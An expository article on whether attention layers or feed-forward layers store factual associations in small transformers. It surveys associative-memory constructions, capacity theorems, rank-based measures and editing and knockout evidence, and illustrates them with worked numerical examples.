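# Whether attention or feed-forward layers store facts in small transformers

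## What it means for a layer to store a fact

A transformer is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets a transformer's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. A trained model can then complete "the capital of France is" with "Paris". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so it must come from the weights. A transformer has two main kinds of layer, attention layers and feed-forward layers, and studies of pretrained language models have mostly found that facts are stored in the feed-forward layers. But *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that in a small transformer either kind of layer can store all the facts. These findings may not conflict, because the studies and the proof use "store" in different senses.

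### The parts of a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of d numbers that represents it inside the network, where d may range from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Training normally adjusts the embeddings along with the other parameters, but theorists often freeze them at their random starting values to simplify the mathematics.

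Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets later layers read what earlier ones added. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's output embedding (multiplying matching entries and summing the results).

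Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads working side by side. Take a head that writes to position t, and let xₜ be the residual stream there and xₛ the stream at some position s that the head can read. The head computes a score for every such s,

xₛᵀ W_Kᵀ W_Q xₜ,

and turns the scores into positive weights aₛ that sum to 1. It then adds to the stream at t the sum, over all s, of

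aₛ W_O W_V xₛ.

The query-key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where the head reads from. The value-output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it writes, given what it reads. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two jobs are separable. When the weights aₛ are fixed, the head only multiplies the vectors it reads by one matrix, W_O W_V. In the France prompt, a head at "is" might put most of its weight on "France". It could then copy the vector for France or turn it into something close to "Paris". In the second case, at least part of the fact is stored in the attention layer's parameters.

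A feed-forward layer, which papers usually call an MLP, works on each position separately, so it cannot fetch France from three words back. Its formula is

FF(x) = Vᵀ σ(K x) = σ(k₁·x) v₁ + σ(k₂·x) v₂ + … + σ(kₘ·x) vₘ.

K and V are matrices with m rows of d numbers each, and kᵢ and vᵢ are their rows. The width m is typically four times d. The function σ acts on one number at a time. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each pair (kᵢ, vᵢ) is a neuron. It compares the input with kᵢ and, if they match, adds a multiple of vᵢ to the stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) called the kᵢ keys and the vᵢ values in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and these are still the usual names. Many current models use a gated variant, in which each neuron multiplies the results of two comparisons.

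Attention also has "keys" and "values", but the head computes them from the prompt and discards them afterwards. For this reason, *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assigns short-term memory to attention and lasting knowledge to the feed-forward layers. But attention's weight matrices W_V and W_O are as permanent as the feed-forward matrices K and V, and nothing in the architecture prevents them from storing facts.

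### Facts and recall

A fact, in this literature, is a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a mapping from the pair (France, capital) to Paris. With S subjects and R relations, there are S times R facts. D is the largest number of different answers any one relation has. For example, "continent" has at most seven, while "capital" has about as many as there are countries. Each pair has exactly one answer, so the definition excludes "a city in France", which has many.

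A model recalls a fact if the right answer gets the highest score of all tokens. If the answer is "Paris", the final vector has to match the embedding of "Paris" better than any other token's, but it need not look much like it. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the same test to a feed-forward layer on its own, and call the gap between the right answer's score and a wrong one's the margin. A layer whose smallest margin was barely above zero passed this test but still gave wrong answers when they placed it in a transformer, behind an attention layer whose outputs are slightly noisy.

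### Memory as a sum of outer products

A single matrix can already work as a memory. The outer product u eᵀ of two vectors is the matrix with uᵢeⱼ in row i and column j. Multiply it by any vector x and the result is u, scaled by the dot product of e and x. If x is e itself, and e has length 1, the result is exactly u. To store many pairs, add up their outer products:

W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ.

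This is an associative memory, which returns the output vector stored with a given input vector. Teuvo Kohonen studied such matrices in 1972, and *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes them as one of the foundational ideas of neural networks.

Suppose the relation is "continent", the vectors have dimension d = 2, and the output vectors are (0, 1) for Europe and (1, 0) for Asia. Suppose also that the input vectors are (1, 0) for France and (0, 1) for Japan, which are orthogonal (their dot product is zero). The memory W then has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and multiplying W by the France vector gives exactly (0, 1), the vector for Europe.

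If Japan's vector is changed to (0.6, 0.8), it still has length 1, but its dot product with France's vector is 0.6. W then has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), and France returns (0.6, 1). Europe still scores higher than Asia, 1 to 0.6, but France's output now includes part of Japan's answer. This is called interference. If India is added at (0.6, −0.8), also stored with Asia, the rows of W become (1.2, 0) and (1, 0). France now returns (1.2, 1), so Asia scores higher than Europe and the answer is wrong. Japan and India each add 0.6 to France's Asia score because both are stored with Asia.

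| What holds the pairs | Score of Europe for France | Score of Asia for France | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix, France and Japan orthogonal | 1 | 0 | Europe |
| Matrix, France and Japan overlapping | 1 | 0.6 | Europe |
| Matrix, India added | 1 | 1.2 | Asia |
| Three-neuron feed-forward layer, India included | 1 | 0 | Europe |

No other matrix would fix the third case. The vectors for Japan and India add up to 1.2 times the vector for France, and multiplication by a matrix preserves sums, so if Japan and India both come out nearer to Asia than to Europe, France must too. One solution is to change the embeddings. With d equal to 3, the countries can be placed at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which removes the interference. The other solution is to use a nonlinear layer. Three ReLU neurons with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and values Europe, Asia and Asia, get all three countries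 right without changing the embeddings.

When d is large, a d-dimensional space has room for far more than d vectors that are almost orthogonal to one another. The dot product of two random vectors is a sum of d small terms, about half of them positive and half negative, and these nearly cancel in high dimensions. For vectors of length 1, the dot product's typical size is 1/√d, which is about 0.7 when d is 2 and 0.01 when d is 10,000.

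Interference from the other stored pairs still adds up. Zhong and colleagues calculate that with N stored pairs, the squared length of the interference is about N/d times that of the right output, and conclude that N should not much exceed d. This limit applies to recovering the stored vector itself. More pairs can be stored if the output only has to match the right answer better than any other, because the interference points in a roughly random direction and little of it lies along any one wrong answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that, under this test, a matrix of d² numbers can hold nearly d² pairs if the answers all differ. Both calculations assume random vectors. The embeddings of real language models are less evenly spread, and Garcia and colleagues show that this lowers the number of facts the layers they construct can hold.

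In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues treated the feed-forward weights of pretrained language models as memories of this kind, to edit the facts in them. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) treated attention matrices the same way and studied how training turns weights into such memories. The researchers froze the embeddings and several other matrices of a two-layer transformer at random values and trained the rest to predict sequences of characters. Each trained matrix came to behave closely like the sum of outer products that would solve the task. They explained this match by showing that, with frozen embeddings, each step of training adds outer products of output and input embeddings to the matrix, weighted by how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the true ones. In this account, a query-key matrix stores which vectors should attract attention, and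 a value-output matrix stores what to write when they do.

Bietti and colleagues also point out that a matrix, given the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital", returns the sum of what it returns for each, so it cannot attach a new vector to the combination. Elhage and colleagues saw an effect of this limit in trained one-layer models with attention but no feed-forward layers. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay". A fact depends on subject and relation together, so any scheme for storing facts in attention has to overcome this limit.

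### Three meanings of "stores"

The statement "this layer stores the fact" can mean that some setting of the layer's weights would make the model answer correctly. A construction, meaning weights written down by hand like the three neurons above for three countries, proves that a layer of a given size is big enough. An impossibility argument, like the one about Japan and India, proves that a layer is too small. Neither kind of proof shows which weights training will produce. Nichani and colleagues partly address this by noting that a single step of gradient descent on a suitable loss produces the sum of outer products, though their result concerns one matrix on its own and not a whole transformer.

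A stronger claim is that training put the fact in this layer. If so, replacing the layer should replace the fact. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer around a frozen feed-forward layer that already held facts about who wrote which book. They then swapped in a feed-forward layer with a tenth of the facts changed and adjusted nothing else. The model gave the new answers for the changed facts and kept the old ones elsewhere, scoring 0.999 out of 1. Because the layer held the facts before the transformer was trained, this result doesn't show where training would have put them. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) run a test closer to ordinary language models. They teach a pretrained model new facts, copy selected weight matrices from the retrained model back into the original, and check whether the original can now answer. Training a model with one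 kind of layer missing or frozen shows that the remaining parts can learn the facts, but an intact model might store them elsewhere.

Most work on pretrained models supports a different claim, that recall depends on the layer. The usual evidence is a knockout, which sets a component's output to zero or blocks it, or a patch, which replaces the output with one from another run. Nief and colleagues object that both methods also overwrite whatever earlier layers contributed to that output, so neither can distinguish a component that retrieves the fact from one that passes it along. Knockouts can also miss storage. In some of the models Nief and colleagues tested, either of two routes was enough to produce the answer, so cutting only one may change little.

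Editing a layer so that the model gives a new answer is probably not better evidence that the layer stores the fact, because a successful edit mostly shows that the edited component can override the answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. To measure which feed-forward layers carried each answer, they garbled the subject with noise and restored those layers' normal output. They then edited each fact at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the measurements of where each fact was carried explained only 0.1 percentage points more. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness,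 which raises the same problem although it is not factual recall. Well-optimised edits at 16 attention heads chosen at random from 1,024 often worked as well as edits at the 16 heads picked out by a standard search.

A layer can also be necessary for recall without storing any facts. If an attention head only copies "France" to the end of the prompt, removing it prevents the model from naming the capital, wherever the capital is stored. The same can be true of a feed-forward layer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction in which each subject's embedding contains the answers to all its relations in separate blocks, and the feed-forward layer only selects the block for the requested relation. The number of neurons the layer needs grows with the number of relations but only logarithmically with the number of subjects, which is far too slow for it to contain a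 list of the facts. Removing the layer would prevent the model from selecting the right answer but leave all the answers in the embeddings.

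## Proofs that attention alone can hold the facts

A single matrix can only add what it returns for "France" to what it returns for "capital", but an attention layer can still hold a table of facts if that sum identifies the answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that it does in a one-layer transformer, provided that no two relations share an answer. Many real relations do share answers, such as a person's country of birth and country of residence. For these, the relation has to influence where the attention goes.

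### The task and the model

The task uses a fixed table that gives one answer for each of the S × R pairs of subject and relation. Each prompt has T tokens. One subject and one relation appear at random positions among the first T − 1, and noise tokens, which represent words irrelevant to the answer, fill the rest. The last token is always the same end token, after which the model has to predict the answer. With T = 6, a prompt might be noise, "capital", noise, noise, "France" and the end token, and the answer would be "Paris".

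Nichani and colleagues assume that no two relations share an answer. The relations "president" and "capital" satisfy this, because no president is a capital city. Subjects may share an answer within one relation, so the answer for "currency" can be the euro for both France and Germany.

The full model has a single attention layer with H heads, followed by a feed-forward layer, but the attention-only result omits the feed-forward layer. Each head has a head dimension d_h, which is usually much smaller than d. Each of its four matrices has d_h × d entries, so the attention layer has 4·H·d_h·d weights. The model has no residual stream, and it compares the heads' summed output at the end token directly with the answers' embeddings.

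Each token has a frozen random unit vector that serves as both its input and its output embedding. These vectors don't depend on the facts, so the attention-only model can store the facts only in its attention weights.

### Two votes for the right answer

The construction divides the subjects into groups, does the same with the relations, and assigns one head to each group. Each head has to find out whether the prompt contains a token from its group. Its query always comes from the end token and is therefore the same in every prompt. Writing e(z) for the embedding of token z, the query-key matrices satisfy

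W_Kᵀ W_Q = β · [ Σ e(z) e(end)ᵀ + ½ e(end) e(end)ᵀ ],

where the sum runs over the tokens z in the head's group and β is a large number. This is an associative memory built from outer products. Tokens in the group get a score of about β, the end token gets about β/2, and all others get about 0. When β is large enough, practically all the attention goes to the highest score. The head therefore reads its group's token if the prompt contains one and the end token if it doesn't. Since a prompt has one subject and one relation, exactly two heads read something other than the end token.

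Each head's value-output matrices form a second associative memory, which returns zero for the end token. For a subject, it returns the sum of the vectors of that subject's answers, one for each relation. For a relation, it returns the sum of the vectors of all the answers the relation can have. Each vector in these sums raises the score of one answer.

Suppose the table has two countries, France and Japan, and two relations, "capital" and "currency". If the prompt contains "France" and "capital", the votes are as follows.

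| Answer | Votes from "France" | Votes from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Euro | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only Paris gets two votes. Another answer could get two only if it were both France's answer to some other relation and a possible answer to "capital", which the assumption about different answers rules out. The layer doesn't need a vector for the combination of France and capital, because only the right answer appears in both sums.

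With random embeddings, interference makes the votes inexact. Nichani and colleagues show that in a large enough layer, every vote is within 1/5 of its intended value of 1 or 0. The right answer then scores at least 4/5 + 4/5 = 8/5, and every other answer at most 6/5 + 1/5 = 7/5. With high probability over the random embeddings, this holds for all facts in the table at once.

### How large the layer has to be

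The theorem requires, up to constant and logarithmic factors, that the embedding dimension d be at least the larger of R and D, and that the number of heads times the head dimension, H·d_h, be at least S + R. Under these conditions, with high probability, there is an attention-only layer that answers every prompt correctly.

The condition on d comes from the number of answer vectors in one sum. A subject contributes the vectors of up to R answers, and a relation contributes those of up to D. Two random vectors overlap by about 1/√d, so a sum of n answer vectors adds an error of about √(n/d) to the score of a wrong answer. To keep this error below 1/5, d has to be larger than n by a constant factor.

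The condition on H·d_h comes from the number of tokens that one head can tell apart. The value matrix compresses d dimensions into d_h, where two random vectors overlap by about 1/√d_h. When the head reads "France", its output therefore also includes a small part of the votes of every other subject in the group. The error is largest when many of those subjects share an answer, as Japan and India did with Asia. With g subjects in the group, it can reach about √(g/d_h), so a group can't have many more than d_h members. Covering S + R tokens then takes about (S + R)/d_h heads. The query-key matrices also limit each head, but more loosely, to about d tokens.

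If there are at least as many subjects (S) as relations (R), and at least as many relations as answers per relation (D), the two conditions together require a number of weights roughly proportional to the number of facts, S × R. When D is larger than R, attention needs more weights per fact. For example, 200 countries and 10 relations give 2,000 facts. If one of the relations is "capital", which has 200 different answers, H·d_h has to be about 210 and d about 200. Their product is 42,000, or 21 per fact. Storing the facts in the feed-forward layer avoids the need for these extra weights.

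These figures leave out the logarithmic factors. The formal version of the theorem multiplies both conditions by the sixth power of a logarithm, a factor in the tens of millions for 32 subjects, 32 relations, a vocabulary of 400 tokens and a 1% chance of failure. The theorem therefore shows how the layer has to grow with the table, but it is little help in estimating how large a small model needs to be in practice.

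The proof constructs these weights directly, so it also doesn't show whether training would find them. Nichani and colleagues' proof that training succeeds covers only a simplified layer with one head, no softmax (the step that turns scores into weights summing to 1) and embeddings that are all orthogonal to one another.

### Relations that share answers

The assumption that relations have different answers excludes many ordinary facts. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* drops this assumption and lets all relations share one set of answers, which it describes as a strictly harder task.

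Suppose Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia. When the prompt is about her country of birth, her name adds one vote for each country, since both are among her answers. If someone else in the table was born in Malaysia, "born in" also adds one vote for each, and the countries tie at two votes. The same tie occurs whenever the subject's answer to a different relation is also a possible answer to the one in the prompt.

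Votes of different sizes can break some of these ties. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, gives an example in which a single head stores six facts about three people. Astrid is as above, Bernard was born in Singapore and still lives there, and Colin was born in Malaysia and still lives there. The prompt is simply a name followed by "born in" or "lives in", each of which counts as one token. The head always gives half its attention to the name and half to the relation. Its value-output matrices produce these votes:

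| Token | Vote for Malaysia | Vote for Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

The score of each country is the average of the votes from the two tokens in the prompt.

| Prompt | Malaysia | Singapore | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid born in | 0 | 1 | Singapore |
| Astrid lives in | 1 | 0 | Malaysia |
| Bernard born in | 0 | 3 | Singapore |
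| Bernard lives in | 1 | 2 | Singapore |
| Colin born in | 2 | 1 | Malaysia |
| Colin lives in | 3 | 0 | Malaysia |

All six answers are right. "Born in" favours Singapore and "lives in" favours Malaysia, but the votes from Bernard and Colin are large enough to override this. Astrid's row contains only zeros, so both facts about her depend entirely on the rows for the two relations. Looking up "Astrid" in the value-output matrices would therefore not show where she was born or lives. Wong notes that the table of votes doesn't look like the list of birthplaces or the list of residences, and that it is hard to say where a particular fact is even in handmade examples.

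This method works because only Astrid has two different answers. It would also work for other people who moved from Singapore to Malaysia. But suppose the table also has Diana, who moved the other way, from Malaysia to Singapore. For each token, subtract its vote for Malaysia from its vote for Singapore, and write the token's name for the difference. The head answers correctly for Astrid and Diana only if

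Astrid + born in > 0,

Astrid + lives in < 0,

Diana + born in < 0,

Diana + lives in > 0.

Adding the first and last conditions shows that the four differences have a positive sum, but adding the other two shows that the same sum is negative, so no set of votes can satisfy all four conditions. This is the exclusive-or problem, a standard example of a function that sums of separate contributions can't compute.

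More heads, a larger d or better embeddings would not help, as long as every head gives the two tokens fixed, equal weights. The argument requires only that each score is one number from the subject plus one from the relation. It therefore also applies to the construction of Nichani and colleagues, whatever the sizes of the votes, because each head's output there depends on only the subject or only the relation.

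### Letting the relation direct the attention

Attention weights can vary. They must sum to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. What a head takes from the subject can therefore depend on the relation, and its output is then no longer a sum of separate contributions from the two.

Two heads are enough to store the facts about Astrid and Diana. The first attends to the name when the relation is "born in", and the second when it is "lives in". Otherwise, each head attends to the relation token and outputs nothing. The first head's value-output matrices map Astrid to Singapore and Diana to Malaysia, and the second head's map Astrid to Malaysia and Diana to Singapore. Each head is therefore an ordinary associative memory for one relation.

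*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that such switching works for any number of relations, with one head for each. One coordinate of every embedding is 1 for subjects and −1 for relations, and each head's key is this coordinate times a large constant. The query comes from the relation token at the end of the prompt, and is positive if the relation is the head's own and negative otherwise. Since the score is the product of query and key, the head attends to the subject when the query is positive and to the relation token when it is negative. The construction requires an embedding dimension of 6R log₂ S + 6 log₂ R + 1, which is about 620 for 1,000 subjects and 10 relations. A deeper version has only two heads per layer but 1 + log₂ R layers. The first layer copies the subject's answers to the relation token, and each later layer erases half of the remaining answers until only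 the right one is left.

Both versions still rely on subject embeddings that already contain the answers, so the proof shows only that attention can select an answer without a feed-forward layer. For the attention weights to hold the facts, each head needs an associative memory instead of copying, as in the example with Astrid and Diana. The number of subjects a head can hold depends on how often answers repeat within a relation. If nearly all the answers differ, Nichani and colleagues' result for single matrices implies that one head can hold about d·d_h subjects with their answers, and that the value-output matrices need roughly as many weights as there are facts. If many subjects share an answer, a head may hold only about d_h subjects, and the layer needs many more heads.

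The same kind of switching is possible when every prompt ends with the same end token, as in the task of Nichani and colleagues, even though the query is then the same in every prompt. The head for "born in" can give subjects a high attention score, all other relations a higher one, and "born in" a low one. It then attends mostly to the subject when the prompt contains "born in", and mostly to the relation when the prompt contains a different one, such as "lives in".

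The query-key matrices can even hold the facts themselves. Suppose that, in a single head, the value-output matrices map both Astrid and Diana to Malaysia, and both relations to Singapore. If the head attends to the name in "Astrid lives in" and "Diana born in", and to the relation in "Astrid born in" and "Diana lives in", it correctly outputs Malaysia for the first two prompts and Singapore for the last two. The value-output matrices treat the two women alike, so the difference between them is stored only in the query-key matrices, which determine when the head attends to each name.

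### Measuring facts and layers by rank

Counting facts can overstate how much a layer has to store, because facts often follow patterns. Wong proposes a measure that accounts for these patterns and applies to both a set of facts and an attention layer. It starts from a three-dimensional table with one axis for subjects, one for relations and one for answers. An entry is 1 if its subject, relation and answer form a fact, and 0 otherwise. A table is simple if each entry is the product of three numbers, one for the subject, one for the relation and one for the answer. The rank of a table is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to it. Matrix rank is defined the same way, as the smallest number of outer products that add up to the matrix.

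The six facts about Astrid, Bernard and Colin have rank 3. For both relations, one simple table can assign Astrid and Colin to Malaysia, and another can assign Bernard to Singapore. These two tables get five of the six facts right, and a third simple table corrects Astrid's country of birth. Wong's full example adds the two countries' currencies, which raises the number of facts to eight and the rank to 5.

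There is no known efficient way to compute the rank of a large table of this kind, so Wong uses an upper bound. He counts the different answers that occur for each relation and adds up these counts, then does the same for each subject. The bound is the smaller of the two totals. In the example with eight facts, both totals are 6.

An attention layer scores every answer for every pair of subject and relation, and these scores form a table of the same shape. The table's rank is at most d + H·d_vo·R, where d_vo is the head dimension of the value-output matrices. Wong expects the rank after training to be at least d + H·d_vo, assuming without proof that training makes the contributions of different heads overlap as little as possible. Neither formula contains d_qk, the head dimension of the query-key matrices, which Wong allows to differ from d_vo.

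Wong shows that a layer can memorise a set of facts whose rank is higher than the layer's own, because the right answer only needs the highest score. For example, n answers can sit at different points on a circle, with the same n points as the outputs for n prompts. Each point has a larger dot product with itself than with any other, so every prompt gets its own answer. The matrix of scores has rank 2, but the matrix that marks the n winning answers has rank n. The layer can also give any output for meaningless prompts such as "Malaysia born in", which can lower the rank it needs. For instance, five facts with five different subjects, five different relations and the same answer have rank 5, but a layer of rank 1 can get them all right by always giving that answer.

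Wong paired 364 very small attention layers with 548 random sets of up to 200 facts and trained 3,947 of the pairs. The layers had at most four heads and an embedding dimension of at most 6. When the highest-scoring answer counted as the layer's answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise sets with a rank of about 80. When the right answer needed a probability of at least 0.75, the layers could memorise sets with three to four times their own rank, and this fell to one to two times at 0.95. At 0.99 they failed even on sets of lower rank than their own, though Wong suggests that longer training might have helped.

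For a fixed sum of the head dimensions d_vo and d_qk, and so a fixed number of attention weights, accuracy was higher when d_vo was larger. This fits the idea that the value-output matrices hold most of the facts. Increasing d_qk still helped when d_vo was small, which Wong's formulas don't predict, possibly because the query-key matrices can hold some facts too, as they do for Astrid and Diana in the single-head example.

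The experiments can't show that the attention weights held all the facts, because Wong calculates the ranks from products of the attention matrices with the input and output embeddings. A fact stored partly in the embeddings could give the same ranks. Wong also expects the direct path from the relation's embedding to the output to take over some of the votes. He connects this summing of votes to the additive recall that other researchers reported in pretrained language models.

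### A value matrix that learned to be a memory

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence that training can turn an attention matrix into a memory. Their paper, *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, starts from a failure of pretrained models. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". But if the prompt first states that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 answers "Chicago". They suggest that words in the prompt act as clues to an answer, even when the meaning of the sentence doesn't support that answer.

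In a task called latent concept association, each token corresponds to a string of m bits, which stand for hidden properties. For a given answer, the prompt consists mostly of tokens whose strings differ from the answer's in only a few bits, much as "France" and "capital" each share a property with "Paris". The other tokens are random. The model has to name the answer, which normally doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has one attention layer, with no feed-forward layer and no residual stream, and a single value matrix W_V replaces the value-output matrices.

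Jiang and colleagues prove that a simple construction solves the task without the random tokens if the prompt is long enough. The embeddings are orthogonal and have length 1, and the head spreads its attention evenly over the prompt. W_V stores each token as the output for its neighbours, the m tokens that differ from it in exactly one bit. The score of a possible answer is the share of the prompt made up of its neighbours.

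With m = 3, suppose the answer is 000 and the prompt contains 100, 010 and 001 equally often. All three are neighbours of 000, so 000 scores 1. The next highest score is 2/3, for tokens such as 110, which neighbours two of the three. If W_V were the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged, each token's score would be its own share of the prompt. The right answer would score 0, because it isn't in the prompt, and each of its three neighbours would score 1/3.

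They then trained all the weights together on prompts in which half of the tokens before the last one were random. Replacing the trained W_V with the constructed one lowered accuracy only a little, and far less than replacing it with a matrix that stored random pairs. This is good evidence that the trained matrix worked as the kind of memory the theory describes. But the model had no feed-forward layer that could have held the associations instead. The associations also follow a rule about similar bit strings, whereas facts such as the names of the capitals of France and Japan follow no rule.

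The trained model also reproduced the failure with the Eiffel Tower. When Jiang and colleagues mixed tokens from the prompts for two different answers, the model increasingly favoured the second answer as that answer's share of the tokens grew.

In a further test, they fixed W_V to the identity matrix and trained the rest of the model. Accuracy on short prompts fell considerably, more at 64 tokens than at 128. The construction with orthogonal embeddings would have failed completely, but the trained model did not, because training could still change its embeddings, which then served part of the value matrix's function. After training, the dot product of two tokens' embeddings decreased almost linearly with the number of bits in which the tokens differed. A token absent from the prompt could then score highly if similar tokens filled the prompt.

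## Proofs that the feed-forward layer can hold the facts, and what the exchange costs

A feed-forward layer can respond to a subject and a relation in combination, which a sum of votes can't do. Nichani and colleagues prove that with this layer, attention in the same task only has to copy the subject and the relation to the end of the prompt. The feed-forward layer then looks up the pair, using roughly as many weights as there are facts. Their attention-only construction can need far more weights, depending mainly on how many different answers each relation has.

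### The capacity of one matrix

The proof extends an argument about a single matrix. Take an associative memory W that stores N pairs of random vectors of length 1, with inputs eᵢ and outputs uᵢ. When the input is e₁, the right answer is u₁. Its lead over a wrong answer such as u₂ is the difference between their scores:

(u₁ − u₂)·(W e₁) = Σᵢ [(u₁ − u₂)·uᵢ] (eᵢ·e₁).

The term for i = 1 is the signal, which is close to 1. All other terms are interference. From i = 3 onwards, each is a product of two small numbers. The overlap eᵢ·e₁ is typically about 1/√d, and (u₁ − u₂)·uᵢ is about √(2/d), so their product is about √2/d. Because the signs are random, N such terms add up to only about √N times the size of one, or √(2N)/d. The term for i = 2 is larger, about 1/√d, because u₂ fully matches itself, but there is only one such term. The signal itself also varies by about 1/√d. The lead is therefore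 about 1, with a typical error of

√(2/d + 2N/d²).

This error is small if d is large and N is well below d². The limit on N is a little lower than d² because, for every input, the right answer has to score higher than every wrong one. For example, with d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the typical error is about 0.15. There are about 100 million comparisons, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the largest should be between five and six times the typical one, or about 0.83. This is less than 1, so the matrix should get all 10,000 pairs right. With 100,000 pairs, the typical error is 0.45 and many answers would be wrong. Nichani and colleagues prove that d² has to exceed N only by a power of log N.

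Their calculation assumes that each input has a different answer. If many inputs share an answer, their errors add up as they do within an attention head, and in the worst case the matrix can hold only about d pairs.

### Raising the similarity to a power

A matrix weights each stored answer by the similarity eᵢ·x between its input vector and the current input x. Suppose a memory weights it by a power of this similarity instead, so that its output is

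u₁(e₁·x)ᵏ + u₂(e₂·x)ᵏ + … + u_N(e_N·x)ᵏ.

An exact match still counts as 1, but partial matches count for less. In the earlier example with three countries, Japan and India each had a similarity of 0.6 to France, so together they gave Asia a higher score than Europe. Squaring the similarities is enough to correct this.

| Power k | Score of Europe for France | Score of Asia for France | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
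| 1 (a matrix) | 1 | 1.2 | Asia |
| 2 | 1 | 0.72 | Europe |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 | Europe |

The effect is much stronger in high dimensions. With d = 10,000, two random vectors have a similarity of about 0.01, and cubing that gives about a millionth. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield studied memories of this kind in 2016.

A feed-forward layer can approximate such a memory. Nichani and colleagues choose the key kⱼ of every neuron at random and set its value to

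vⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ h(kⱼ·eᵢ) uᵢ,

where h is a polynomial. Each neuron's value is thus a weighted sum of all the stored answers. Given an input x, the layer returns

Σᵢ uᵢ · [ (1/m) Σⱼ h(kⱼ·eᵢ) σ(kⱼ·x) ].

The expression in square brackets is an average over the neurons that measures how similarly they respond to eᵢ and x. If h is the Hermite polynomial of degree k, this average approaches a constant times (eᵢ·x)ᵏ as the number of neurons grows.

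With only m neurons, the average is off by about 1/√m for each stored pair. The answers in those pairs overlap with the two answers being compared by about 1/√d, so N pairs add an error of about √(N/(m·d)). Raising the power k doesn't reduce this error. Once k is large enough to remove the ordinary interference, the layer can therefore hold about m·d pairs, up to logarithmic factors. It has 2·m·d weights, so it uses about two weights per pair.

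This construction spreads every fact over all the neurons, so no neuron stands for a particular fact. The three-neuron layer for France, Japan and India had one neuron per country. That layout is easier to read, but it takes 2·N·d weights to store N pairs, d times as many as this construction.

Unlike this outline, the complete proof stores the pairs in small adjustments to the random keys instead of in the values, and it allows many inputs to share an answer. It also requires σ to be a polynomial of sufficiently high degree, so it doesn't formally cover ReLU.

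### Attention copies and the feed-forward layer looks up

In the full construction, the query-key matrices find the subject and the relation among the noise tokens, just as in the attention-only version. The value-output matrices, which contained the answers in that version, now only copy the subject's vector into one half of the d-dimensional space and the relation's vector into the other half. The attention layer outputs the sum of the two copies, which is the input to the feed-forward layer.

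The feed-forward layer compares the sum with every fact in the table. If the prompt contains the subject s and the relation r, and a stored fact has the subject s′ and the relation r′, the similarity is proportional to

(s·s′)ᵖ (r·r′)ᵏ,

where p and k are odd numbers of at least 3. Since the two similarities are multiplied, a stored fact has to match the prompt in both respects. Suppose the prompt contains "France" and "capital", different subjects overlap by 0.1, and p is 3. The fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan matches the relation perfectly, but its weight is only 0.1³, or 0.001. In the voting construction, "capital" gives Tokyo a full vote.

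Nichani and colleagues still assume that no two relations share an answer, but the proof of the lookup step doesn't use this assumption. The layer can therefore store the four facts about Astrid and Diana, who moved in opposite directions between Singapore and Malaysia. Each fact has a different combination of subject and relation, and the layer can map each combination to either country.

The model adds the feed-forward layer's output to the vectors that attention copied, and those vectors could interfere with the answer. Nichani and colleagues avoid this by scaling up the feed-forward weights until the answer dominates.

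The theorem has four conditions, which omit constants and logarithmic factors. C is the largest number of facts with the same answer.

| Condition | What it provides |
|---|---|
| d is at least a power of a logarithm | Enough dimensions to tell random vectors apart |
| H·d_h is at least S + R | Enough attention to find and copy the subject and the relation |
| m is at least C | Enough neurons to separate facts that share an answer |
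| m·d is at least S·R | Enough feed-forward weights for all the facts |

The formal condition on d is somewhat stricter. It requires d to be at least some fixed power of S and of R, such as the tenth root. A smaller exponent makes the logarithmic factors in the other conditions larger.

The condition on H·d_h is the same as in the attention-only theorem, even though attention no longer stores any facts. When embeddings are random, one query-key matrix can pick out only about d tokens, so the S + R tokens must be split into about (S + R)/d groups. Each group needs d/d_h heads to copy a d-dimensional vector, which makes about (S + R)/d_h heads in total.

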